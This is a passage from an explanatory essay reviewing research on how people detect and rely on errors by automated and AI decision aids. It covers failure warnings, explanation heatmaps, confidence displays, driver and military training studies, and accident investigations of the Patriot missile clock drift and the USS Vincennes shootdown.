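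The course had no effect on the exam questions, although the researchers had chosen some subjects in which GPT-3.5 was unusually strong and others in which it was unusually weak. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people already had enough information to decide when to rely on the AI. It was far better than they were, so relying on it was usually sensible, and its explanations sometimes indicated that it couldn't answer the question. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its weak subjects are a poor guide to the weaknesses of current models.

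### Telling friends from enemies

Soldiers have faced a similar problem with identification devices that involve no machine learning. With one kind, a unit on a soldier's rifle sends out a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply identifies a friend, but a person who doesn't reply may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has broken.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a series of simulated combat experiments for the Canadian military, in which Jamieson, Wang and others studied how people use such a device. Participants were bad at estimating how reliable the device was. They relied on it according to how much they trusted it, and their trust didn't closely match its real reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate. The researchers judged what was appropriate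 by calculating how willing to shoot an ideal participant would be, given the proportion of enemies and the rewards and penalties for shooting, and comparing real participants with that standard.

Knowing the reliability isn't quite enough to interpret a silence, however. Assume that everyone is either a friend with a transponder or an enemy without one. If a share $q$ of the people are friends and a friend's transponder replies with probability $r$, then

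$$P(\text{friend} \mid \text{no reply}) = \frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)}.$$

If a friend's transponder replies 90% of the time and there are equal numbers of friends and enemies, a silent figure has a 9% chance of being a friend. If nine in ten people in the area are friends, the chance is 47%. The device fails equally often in both places, but a soldier who treated silence the same way in both would kill many more friends in the second. A useful warning would have to include the local proportion of friends or leave the soldier time to consider it.

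How the device presents its reliability also matters. In another experiment by Neyedli and colleagues, people distinguished friends from enemies better when the display showed reliability through a symbol that faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when its reliability and target identification appeared together rather than separately.

A warning had no visible effect in another Canadian experiment. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, gave 24 people a simulated map that showed the positions of friendly soldiers as blue dots. The participants did four rounds of shooting at enemies. The map was accurate in the first round, lagged by 10 seconds in the next two, and was accurate again in the last. The researchers told participants about the lag before the third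 round but not before the second.

Participants shot significantly more friends when the map was late, and warning them about the delay made little difference. They still hit more than 90% of the enemies in every round. A friend who walks for 10 seconds at an ordinary pace ends up about 14 metres from the dot, so a participant who saw a figure and no dot in the same place could easily take the figure for an enemy. The researchers explained in the warning exactly what was wrong with the map, but not where anyone was now. Participants could have relied more on uniforms and equipment, but apparently they didn't do so enough to make a difference.

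The fixed order of the rounds makes this result harder to interpret. Participants had already used the late map for a whole round before the researchers warned them. Some had probably noticed the delay, and others may have got used to shooting whenever they saw no dot. Warning them before they used the late map might have worked better. Bryant and Smith could also have missed a moderate benefit because their sample was small.

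### Training drivers

Driver-assistance systems control some of a car's speed, following distance and steering, so drivers have to notice in time when they need to take over. Training usually teaches them the system's limitations. *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) reports that studies have found mixed results on whether knowing these limitations affects how much drivers trust and rely on the system.

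Training can instead focus on the driver's responsibilities. DeGuzman and Donmez (2024), in *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. One group learned about the system's limitations, another about the driver's responsibilities, and a third had no training. The simulated car monitored whether drivers were paying attention.

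When there was no advance sign of trouble on the road, drivers who had learned about their responsibilities took fewer looks of three seconds or more at a distracting second task than either of the other groups. Both they and the untrained drivers also took over faster than drivers who had learned about the limitations. DeGuzman and Donmez conclude that training on responsibilities may be preferable, especially if the training has to be short.

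Surprisingly, learning a system's limitations could make drivers slower than learning nothing. This may be because drivers with a list in mind wait to see whether the situation is on it. Someone who has learned to keep watching the road is prepared for failures that nobody has listed. Specific examples still seem to help, because the responsibility training had additional benefits in the situations it covered, where drivers spent more time looking at the signs that something was about to happen.

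Advice to always pay attention is more useful to some operators than to others. A driver can usually see a stopped lorry as well as the car's sensors can. A doctor using a classifier that predicts which patients will return to hospital can't yet see whether a prediction is right, and would save no time by using the classifier if they also worked out every case independently. Such operators need to know which cases deserve their attention, and they can't learn this from a general reminder of their responsibilities.

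DeGuzman and Donmez didn't teach any group how the system works, so their experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have been better than either kind of training they tested. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), an American road-safety organisation, says that training can improve drivers' understanding of these systems, but that little is known about which features of training make it effective.

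### Somebody has to find the failures

Someone has to find a failure pattern before operators can be warned about it. Developers can look for these patterns in several ways, some of which Cabrera and colleagues describe. A program called Slice Finder searches test cases for groups on which a model does badly. In metamorphic testing, developers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check whether it does. For example, replacing one person's name with another in a sentence shouldn't change whether a translation system treats the sentence as a question. Developers can also collect user reports and look for recurring complaints.

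A search through recorded features finds only patterns that involve those features. It would miss the X-ray system's trouble with patients who had no chest drain unless someone had recorded who had one. The method of Mozannar and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the images themselves, but it doesn't identify the failure patterns very accurately. The researchers tested it by inventing patterns, such as an AI that is bad at highways, and measuring how well the regions it found matched them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, it scored 0.02 for road photographs, 0.07 for everyday photographs and 0.17 for exam questions. Other methods were no better overall.

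Its rules could still be useful. On real data, a simulated operator who followed 10 of them made errors on 17.8% of new road photographs, compared with about 19% for rules from the rival methods. A rule can improve decisions on average even if it covers only part of the real pattern and includes many unrelated cases. But an operator who learns such a rule may draw the wrong conclusion about a case that the rule wasn't based on.

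Searching through many groups also turns up false patterns. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on every kind of case, and developers divide the test data into 100 groups of 10. They should expect about seven groups to contain three or more errors by chance. The AI will look no more than 70% accurate on those groups, although it has no special weakness in any of them. Developers need to check each apparent pattern on new cases before warning anyone about it.

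All of this depends on knowing the right answers. An army that seldom learns them in combat would have to look for failures in exercises and old data, which may not resemble the next war.

### Missing and outdated warnings

A list of warnings that leaves out some of an AI's failures could make those failures more dangerous. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that warnings lead people to rely more on the AI in all the other cases. In their experiment, the AI was 95% accurate in those other cases, because the researchers had put warnings on both of the groups in which it was weak. If they had left out the warning for the group in which it was 40% accurate, it would have been right in only 21 of the 25 cases without a warning, or 84%. Participants would have had no way to know that accuracy in these cases was lower.

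A longer list leaves out fewer failures, but people ignore warnings that appear constantly. Cabrera and colleagues therefore recommend warning people only about failures that are common or have serious consequences. That seems right, but it means operators will always have to deal with some failures that nobody has mentioned.

Fixing known failures would be better than warning people about them, but developers often can't do so without collecting a lot of new training data. Some developers interviewed by other researchers also found that fixing one problem made a model fail in unrelated ways, so any repair can make the list of warnings out of date.

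Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers repeat their tests after each update and give users new warnings with the new model. This could save operators from discovering the changes by making mistakes, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game had to. The approach works only if developers finish testing before they release the update.

Failure patterns can also change while the model stays the same. If a hospital starts taking X-rays before inserting chest drains, a system that relies on the drains will miss more collapsed lungs. "Look again when there is no drain" would still be good advice, but radiologists would have to follow it much more often, and any accuracy figure printed beside it would be wrong.

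## Experiments on recognising a wrong answer

No list of known failures is complete, so operators sometimes have to recognise a wrong answer that nobody warned them about. Developers try to help by displaying other information with the answer, such as the calculation behind it, the evidence that influenced it most, or the system's confidence. In most experiments this information has helped people catch fewer errors than its designers hoped, and in some it has made errors harder to notice. The better results mostly come from drawing attention to an unusual case, or from letting people study the system before they rely on it.

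### Better detection or more distrust

An operator who starts rejecting more wrong answers may have become better at spotting them, or may have become suspicious of everything. To find out which, researchers also need to know how many right answers the operator rejects. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong outputs rejected}) - z(\text{share of right outputs rejected})$$

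The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. The theory assumes that the operator feels some doubt about every output, feels more on average about wrong ones, and rejects an output when the doubt passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the average doubt about wrong outputs and the average doubt about right ones. A more suspicious operator has a lower threshold and so rejects a larger share of both right and wrong outputs, but d′ stays the same.

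By the formula, an operator who rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 40% of right ones scores $0.84 - (-0.25) \approx 1.1$. An operator who rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones scores $0.25 - (-0.84)$, also about 1.1. The first operator catches a third more errors but is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Whether the extra suspicion helps depends on how common errors are. Under the payoffs in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, both operators earn 1.28 cents per decision with an aid that is right 80% of the time. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the suspicious operator earns 2.1 cents, the other earns 2.7, and someone who accepts every recommendation earns 3.0. An operator who is moderately good at spotting errors can therefore earn less by acting on every doubt than by accepting everything.

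People can be very poor at telling an aid's wrong advice from its correct advice. In Pharmer and colleagues' experiment, students steering a simulated ship rejected 32% of the aid's wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice to turn, which gives a d′ of about 0.1.

### House prices with the workings in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model was a formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, but both versions made the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

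In the first experiment, participants practised on ten New York apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. On ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But on the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. Seeing the formula apparently made them worse at noticing the error rather than more trusting of the model, because greater trust should have made them follow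 it more closely on the ordinary apartments too.

A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, produced the same result. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices themselves before learning anything about the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who got the message corrected the model more, and those who could see the formula did about as well as those who couldn't. Without the message, people who saw the formula again did worse.

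The message only made people look at the apartment, without revealing how the model worked or whether its prediction was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and display such messages automatically. Unlike the accuracy warnings that Cabrera and colleagues tested, this wouldn't require developers to first discover where the main model fails. But a detector would miss some unusual cases and flag many harmless ones.

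The researchers themselves had predicted the failure by seeing how much the formula added for a bathroom, and they designed the strange apartments accordingly. Seeing the formula was therefore very useful to people who were looking for weak points and had time to think. Participants pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of $2.50 had little reason to look for them. An estate agent might also have noticed the bathrooms without help.

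Making an estimate before seeing the AI's advice seems to be good protection against wrong answers, and newer experiments often use some version of this procedure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025, that measured whether people accepted an AI's correct advice and rejected its incorrect advice. Twenty of these used a procedure with several steps, typically with a first decision before the advice appeared. Even so, explanations and other attempts to improve people's reliance had a positive effect in seven experiments, a negative one in five and no clear effect in six. This count doesn't show how large the effects were, and nearly all the participants were novices, but it gives little support to the idea that adding an explanation usually helps.

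### Doctors and heatmaps

Medical Xpress' *Study finds clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave them real cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

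Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a picture that colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. With the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of old age and not of pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. With AI it changed by the following number of percentage points:

| | Without a heatmap | With a heatmap |
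|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two points of the accuracy lost with the biased models, and this difference could easily be due to chance. They are unlikely to recover the full loss, since the 95% confidence interval for their benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, and even 7.2 points is less than two-thirds of the loss. Heatmaps seemed to help nearly as much with the ordinary model as with the biased ones, so there is no sign that they helped clinicians tell good advice from bad.

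This result is discouraging because the fault was visible in the heatmaps. But a clinician had to know what the colours meant, recognise that they lay over bone, realise that bone was irrelevant, and conclude that the diagnosis might be wrong. As Jabbour pointed out in Medical Xpress, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. They also saw only three cases with a biased model, so they had little chance to notice that the heatmaps kept highlighting the wrong areas, and more practice might have helped.

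A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, includes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and because the surgeons always saw the heatmap last, familiarity with the scans could explain the increase. Average accuracy also can't show whether the heatmaps exposed some of the AI's errors while making others more convincing.

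The same review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw altered images showing what would have changed the AI's answer scored higher on understanding, satisfaction and trust than the other two groups. The participants weren't medical experts, though, and a satisfying explanation doesn't necessarily reveal a mistake.

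### When right and wrong answers look alike

Some explanations can't reveal an error even to an expert. Wood's example, the nearly identical heatmaps for a husky and a flute, comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Such a map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin adds that developers who show heatmaps only for the correct answer create false confidence in both the explanation and the system.

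Probability theory makes the problem precise. If $E$ is the explanation that the operator sees, then

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)}{P(\text{right} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}{P(E \mid \text{right})}.$$

An operator cannot use a heatmap to spot errors if it would look the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Suppose an X-ray system is wrong in 20% of cases, and its heatmaps fall outside the lungs for 30% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. A heatmap outside the lungs is then six times as likely when the answer is wrong, and seeing one raises the chance of an error from 20% to 60%. This would be very useful to a radiologist, but somebody has to measure those rates first. A heatmap inside the lungs would still be only weak evidence that the answer was right.

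In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations expose a model that relies on an irrelevant cue. They deliberately trained models to do this, in one case by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that the model learned to associate the tag with that age group. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer more than 85% of the time. They also used stripes and a blurred background as cues.

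Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, then judged classifiers that identified dog breeds. They rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw heatmaps. Others saw scores for how much the model depended on particular concepts, or the training images that had most influenced its answer, or only the answers. The researchers told one group about the possible cues and left the other group uninformed. The median ratings were:

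| | Sound model, uninformed | Faulty model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for uninformed people, and that only concept scores led informed people to reject a faulty model. Explanations did slightly better than that in the ratings. Among uninformed people, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating by a point without changing the sound model's. But the faulty model still received a middling 3, which wouldn't keep a defective system out of a hospital. The training images lowered both ratings, which looks like general distrust. The median ratings are fairly rough, since informed people who saw only the answers preferred the faulty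 model to the sound one.

An operator who knew about the tag and worried about it could also easily reject a good model because of its heatmaps. When the researchers put the tag on images and gave them to a model that didn't depend on it, the heatmaps often highlighted the tag anyway. Concept scores produced fewer false alarms, but people have to decide which concepts to test. Someone would have to think of chest drains before a concept score could show that an X-ray system relied on them. Anyone who already suspects the drains can use the researchers' own check, which is to add or remove the cue and see whether the answer changes.

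### Predicting what the system will do

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict the system's answers to new cases. Someone who can predict the system's answer and also work out the right one can anticipate an error.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six kinds of heatmap with 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, and most of them also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers to seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated the process twice. One model was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the images shown, so participants who only named the right animal would predict its answers badly.

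By the third round, people who hadn't seen heatmaps correctly predicted 63% of this model's answers, while people who had seen the most useful kind predicted 84%. People who saw misleading heatmaps, which marked eye-catching parts of the image and were unrelated to the model, predicted 61%. The benefit therefore came from what the heatmaps showed, not just from having more to look at. Heatmaps also raised correct predictions from 79% to as much as 86% for a model that classified leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart.

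The third model was a widely used image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. None of the heatmaps significantly helped people predict its answers. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows where the important evidence is but not what it is. People can guess the rule when a heatmap highlights snow, but when it highlights a fox's ear, they still don't know whether the model depends on the ear's shape, size or colour. Heatmaps also helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike, which fits this explanation, but a pattern across only three tasks is suggestive at best.

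The fox example is probably closer to what most operators face than the husky example. A competent system that makes mistakes on difficult cases seldom has one glaring fault that a few pictures can reveal. The chest drain example is an exception, and heatmaps might well have helped a radiologist find that pattern sooner.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found mixed results for text and tabular data. They asked 32 students with some training in computing or statistics to predict, with and without explanations, whether a model would call a film review positive or classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. They tested five kinds of explanation and found only two clear benefits. LIME, which lists the features that pushed the output up or down in a particular case, raised the accuracy of income predictions by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Explanations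 that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy by about 10 points when students had to predict how a change to the case would affect the output.

Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, so about one would probably look significant by chance. Some of the other explanations could also have been moderately useful, because the margins of error were wide.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient reason. The students then had to predict the model's answer to an altered sentence in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and a few other words had changed, so the explanation no longer applied. The 13 responses came from students who had seen different kinds of explanation, and only 7 were right.

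The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. Higher ratings didn't reliably go with better predictions, which is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which doctors praise heatmaps.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they can write explanations of their own answers. *ALMANACS* (2023), a test of methods for explaining language models, points out that an explanation can help people predict a model that is often right even if the method that produced it "knows nothing about the model's internals". An explanation of why Paris is the capital of France would help someone predict that a good model will answer "Paris", but it would not help if the model gets the question wrong. *ALMANACS* tries to reward real understanding by testing predictions on questions that differ from those used for the explanations, but an operator reading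 a fluent argument for a wrong answer has no such safeguard.

### Learning from replays

The most ambitious attempt to solve these problems was the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) listed questions that users of AI systems need answered, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme ran for four years and ended in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*).

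In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) studied people who played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II and could choose when to let an AI agent help. The agent was useful in some situations and harmful in others. Players who received explanations better understood when the agent would do well or badly, and they performed better with it. Players who received no explanations did not improve significantly, so practice alone probably wasn't responsible.

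The players saw explanations in replays after a battle, because the researchers thought the agent was too complex for players to read explanations during one. They could select any of the agent's actions and see which conditions had led to it, such as the number of enemies in one part of the map, and what would have changed the decision. They also saw a graph of how well the agent was predicting its own performance. Unlike Jabbour's clinicians, they could compare many actions, look for patterns and apply them later. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for having operators study explanations in training than for putting explanations next to each recommendation.

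Even good explanations need a system that behaves consistently enough to explain. The same team trained an agent to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player collects points and avoids enemies. The agent appeared to dodge enemies cleverly, and people watching could easily imagine that it had a general strategy. But when the researchers removed some of the enemies, which should have made the game easier, its score fell sharply. It had learned only what to do in familiar situations. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in any other scene.

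Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct that impression in an experiment with 18 people. As a measure of confidence, a graph showed how accurately the agent estimated its future score and how far the current situation was from anything in its training. The display also showed how the agent would do if the game changed slightly. People with this information were significantly more willing to accept the agent, rating it 4.0 out of 5 compared with 2.7. Their trust was also higher, at 3.3 compared with 2.6, although the difference fell just short of significance ($p = 0.058$). But they were only slightly better at predicting how well the agent would play, which is a poor outcome when people have become more willing to accept such a brittle agent.

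Druce has since reported better results from RELAX, a newer project that Druce's employer, Charles River Analytics, is developing under a $1.8 million contract with the US Air Force. In JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), Druce said that explanations had significantly improved people's understanding and use of AI agents, and their trust in them. The interview included no effect sizes, and independent trials would be more convincing than a developer's own. Still, people in these studies had to decide when to use an agent that was good in some situations and bad in others, which is a much better test than asking whether they like the explanations.

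### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence figure is simpler than an explanation and can be more useful. A system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Suppose a calibrated aid gets 80 of 100 answers right. It might report 96% confidence in 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 64% confidence in the other 50, of which 32 are right.

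An operator who accepts only the first 50 answers rejects 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 32 of the 80 right ones. The operator achieves a d′ of about 1.5 without knowing anything about the task or the system. Under the assembly-line payoffs, this operator earns 1.6 cents a decision, while one who accepts everything earns nothing. An aid that reported 80% confidence in every answer would also be perfectly calibrated, but its display would be useless for finding errors. A good display has to separate reliable answers from doubtful ones as well as being calibrated.

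People can act on this kind of information when the display is clear. In the Canadian military experiments, participants distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol faded as the device became less reliable. Cabrera and colleagues' warnings were also a rough confidence display. They helped people more with woodpeckers than with hotel reviews, so an operator still needs a better option than accepting a doubtful answer.

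Calibration can also hide a failure pattern. An X-ray system might report 90% confidence for each of 100 patients and be right about 76 of the 80 who have a chest drain and 14 of the 20 who don't. Its overall accuracy is 90%, exactly as reported, but its accuracy for patients without a drain is only 70%. Developers would have to check the calibration separately for those patients, which they can do only if they already suspect a difference.

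Some confidence measures aren't available when the operator needs them. Druce and colleagues had to play each game to the end to calculate how well the Amidar agent was estimating its future score. This measure can be used in a replay, but it can't help someone decide whether to trust the next move.

### Making answers cheap to check

An explanation can also help an operator by making an answer easier to verify. A lawyer who uses a language model to find out whether a contract allows early termination may have to read 80 pages to verify a yes. If the answer includes the number of the relevant clause, the lawyer can read that clause instead. The explanation doesn't have to describe how the model arrived at its answer, just as the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on how its author found it.

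The payoffs from the assembly line show when checking is worthwhile. Suppose a check costs $c$ cents and always reveals whether the answer is right. An operator who checks, and then accepts only right answers, earns $4p - c$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right. Accepting without checking earns $20p - 16$. Checking is therefore better than blind acceptance when

$$c < 16(1 - p).$$

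A check is worth up to 3.2 cents when the aid is right 80% of the time, but only 0.8 cents when it is right 95% of the time. As an aid improves, checks have to take less effort or operators will sensibly stop checking, unless the remaining errors are especially costly. This could explain some of what looks like laziness in experiments on overreliance. It also suggests that operators will often not read a long explanation of a very accurate system's answer, however good the explanation is.

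The experiments with heatmaps fit this account fairly well. People could use a heatmap that highlighted snow because they could see immediately that snow is irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf, but one that highlighted a fox's ear gave them nothing to check. Jabbour's clinicians could have checked whether the highlighted area was relevant to pneumonia, but they had to realise for themselves that they should.

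A quick check covers only what the explanation points to. If a model cites clause 14 of a contract as allowing early termination, a reader can confirm that the clause says so and still miss clause 31, which removes that right. Similarly, if an X-ray system reports a collapsed lung and marks the spot, a radiologist can look there and dismiss a false alarm in seconds. If it reports that the lungs are normal, there may be no spot to mark. The radiologist then has to search the whole image for anything the system missed, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

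## Accident investigations of conventional automated weapons

Experiments can't reproduce the pressure of a real attack, so accidents with automated weapons show more directly what operators know and don't know when a mistake can kill people. Four American accidents have left fairly detailed public records. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, a Patriot missile battery failed to fire at an incoming missile in 1991, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet in 2024. All the weapons were rule-based systems. In every case except the *Vincennes*, somebody in the US armed forces already knew about a fault that contributed to the accident, but the operators had no usable warning of it.

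### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there didn't fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a US General Accounting Office report to Congress, traces the failure to the way the system kept time.

Patriot's radar first searches for anything that moves like a Scud. The computer then calculates where a Scud at that speed should be a moment later, and the system looks only in the area around that position, called the range gate. If the object is there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and can fire. If the computer has put the gate in the wrong place, the system finds nothing and doesn't fire.

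The computer needed an accurate time to place the gate. Its clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted this count into seconds using only 24 binary digits, which lost a little precision. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds for every tenth. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the error by then was

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.343 \text{ seconds.}$$

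A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. The error grew steadily for as long as the system stayed on:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the gate had moved too far for the system to track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had moved about five times as far as the system could tolerate.

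Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they expected crews to move it every few hours. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in one place for long periods and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, specialists in the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. They knew that Patriot couldn't track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so they could have calculated a limit of 20 hours from the data, but they didn't. They assumed that other crews weren't running their systems for even eight hours at a time.

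The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent Patriot users a message saying that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. They didn't specify how long was too long because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

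Restarting the system reset its clock to zero and took at most 90 seconds. The crew could have restarted it every eight hours for the 100 hours and lost less than 20 minutes. This would probably have kept the gate in the right place, and the crew could have followed an order to do it without knowing anything about binary digits. They needed to know the failure pattern, particularly how many hours the system could run before it mattered.

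Someone still had to understand the clock to write that order, because the mechanism explains why the error grows steadily and why a restart removes it. A crew who understood it might also have guessed from the vague message that a restart would help while they waited for the software. GAO's investigators interviewed officials responsible for the software and for Patriot operations, but their report doesn't record whether the crew at Dhahran saw the message or how they interpreted it.

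Even with an accurate clock, the battery might have missed. The Patriot project manager had claimed success against 70% of the Iraqi Scuds, but according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), two of the main documents behind that assessment didn't support it. The Army also collected less data than it could have because American commanders left their portable recorders off, fearing they would shut the system down. The Israelis used theirs and discovered the drift.

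### What the crew of the *Vincennes* believed

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing about 290 people. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking aircraft and missiles and guiding weapons towards them. Aegis recorded what it detected and which buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew had told one another.

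The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found large differences:

| | What the equipment recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly |
| Identity signal | A civilian code throughout, plus one brief military signal on a single console | The signal of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
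| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving to attack |

The sailor who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending had a display that correctly showed it climbing, so the altitude mistake did not come from a fault in Aegis. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story misperceives whatever doesn't fit it. The ship had received warnings of an attack that weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft didn't answer the ship's radio calls.

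The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking his own display. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had made the ship lean sharply. The large screens the captain relied on couldn't show altitude in real time. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

To correct this mistake, the crew needed to look at a number already on the screen. Teaching them more about radar or giving them a list of Aegis's weaknesses would hardly have helped. To that extent, the investigation supports Wood's view that the accident was a failure of teamwork between people and machines.

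Identification equipment, known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The operator had set the equipment to receive replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. This setting didn't follow the airliner as it flew away unless the operator moved it by hand. Radio signals also travelled unusually far in that day's weather. The investigators thought the military signal had probably come from an aircraft on the ground, although they couldn't confirm it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* likewise says that the operator attributed a signal from the airfield to the wrong aircraft.

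To recognize this error, an operator would have had to know the system's state, specifically where the equipment was set to receive signals at that moment. It would also have helped to know that the setting does not follow a moving target and that the weather can carry signals from far away, which are facts about how to use the equipment and how it works. An operator could easily have known all three facts and still failed to put them together in the few minutes available.

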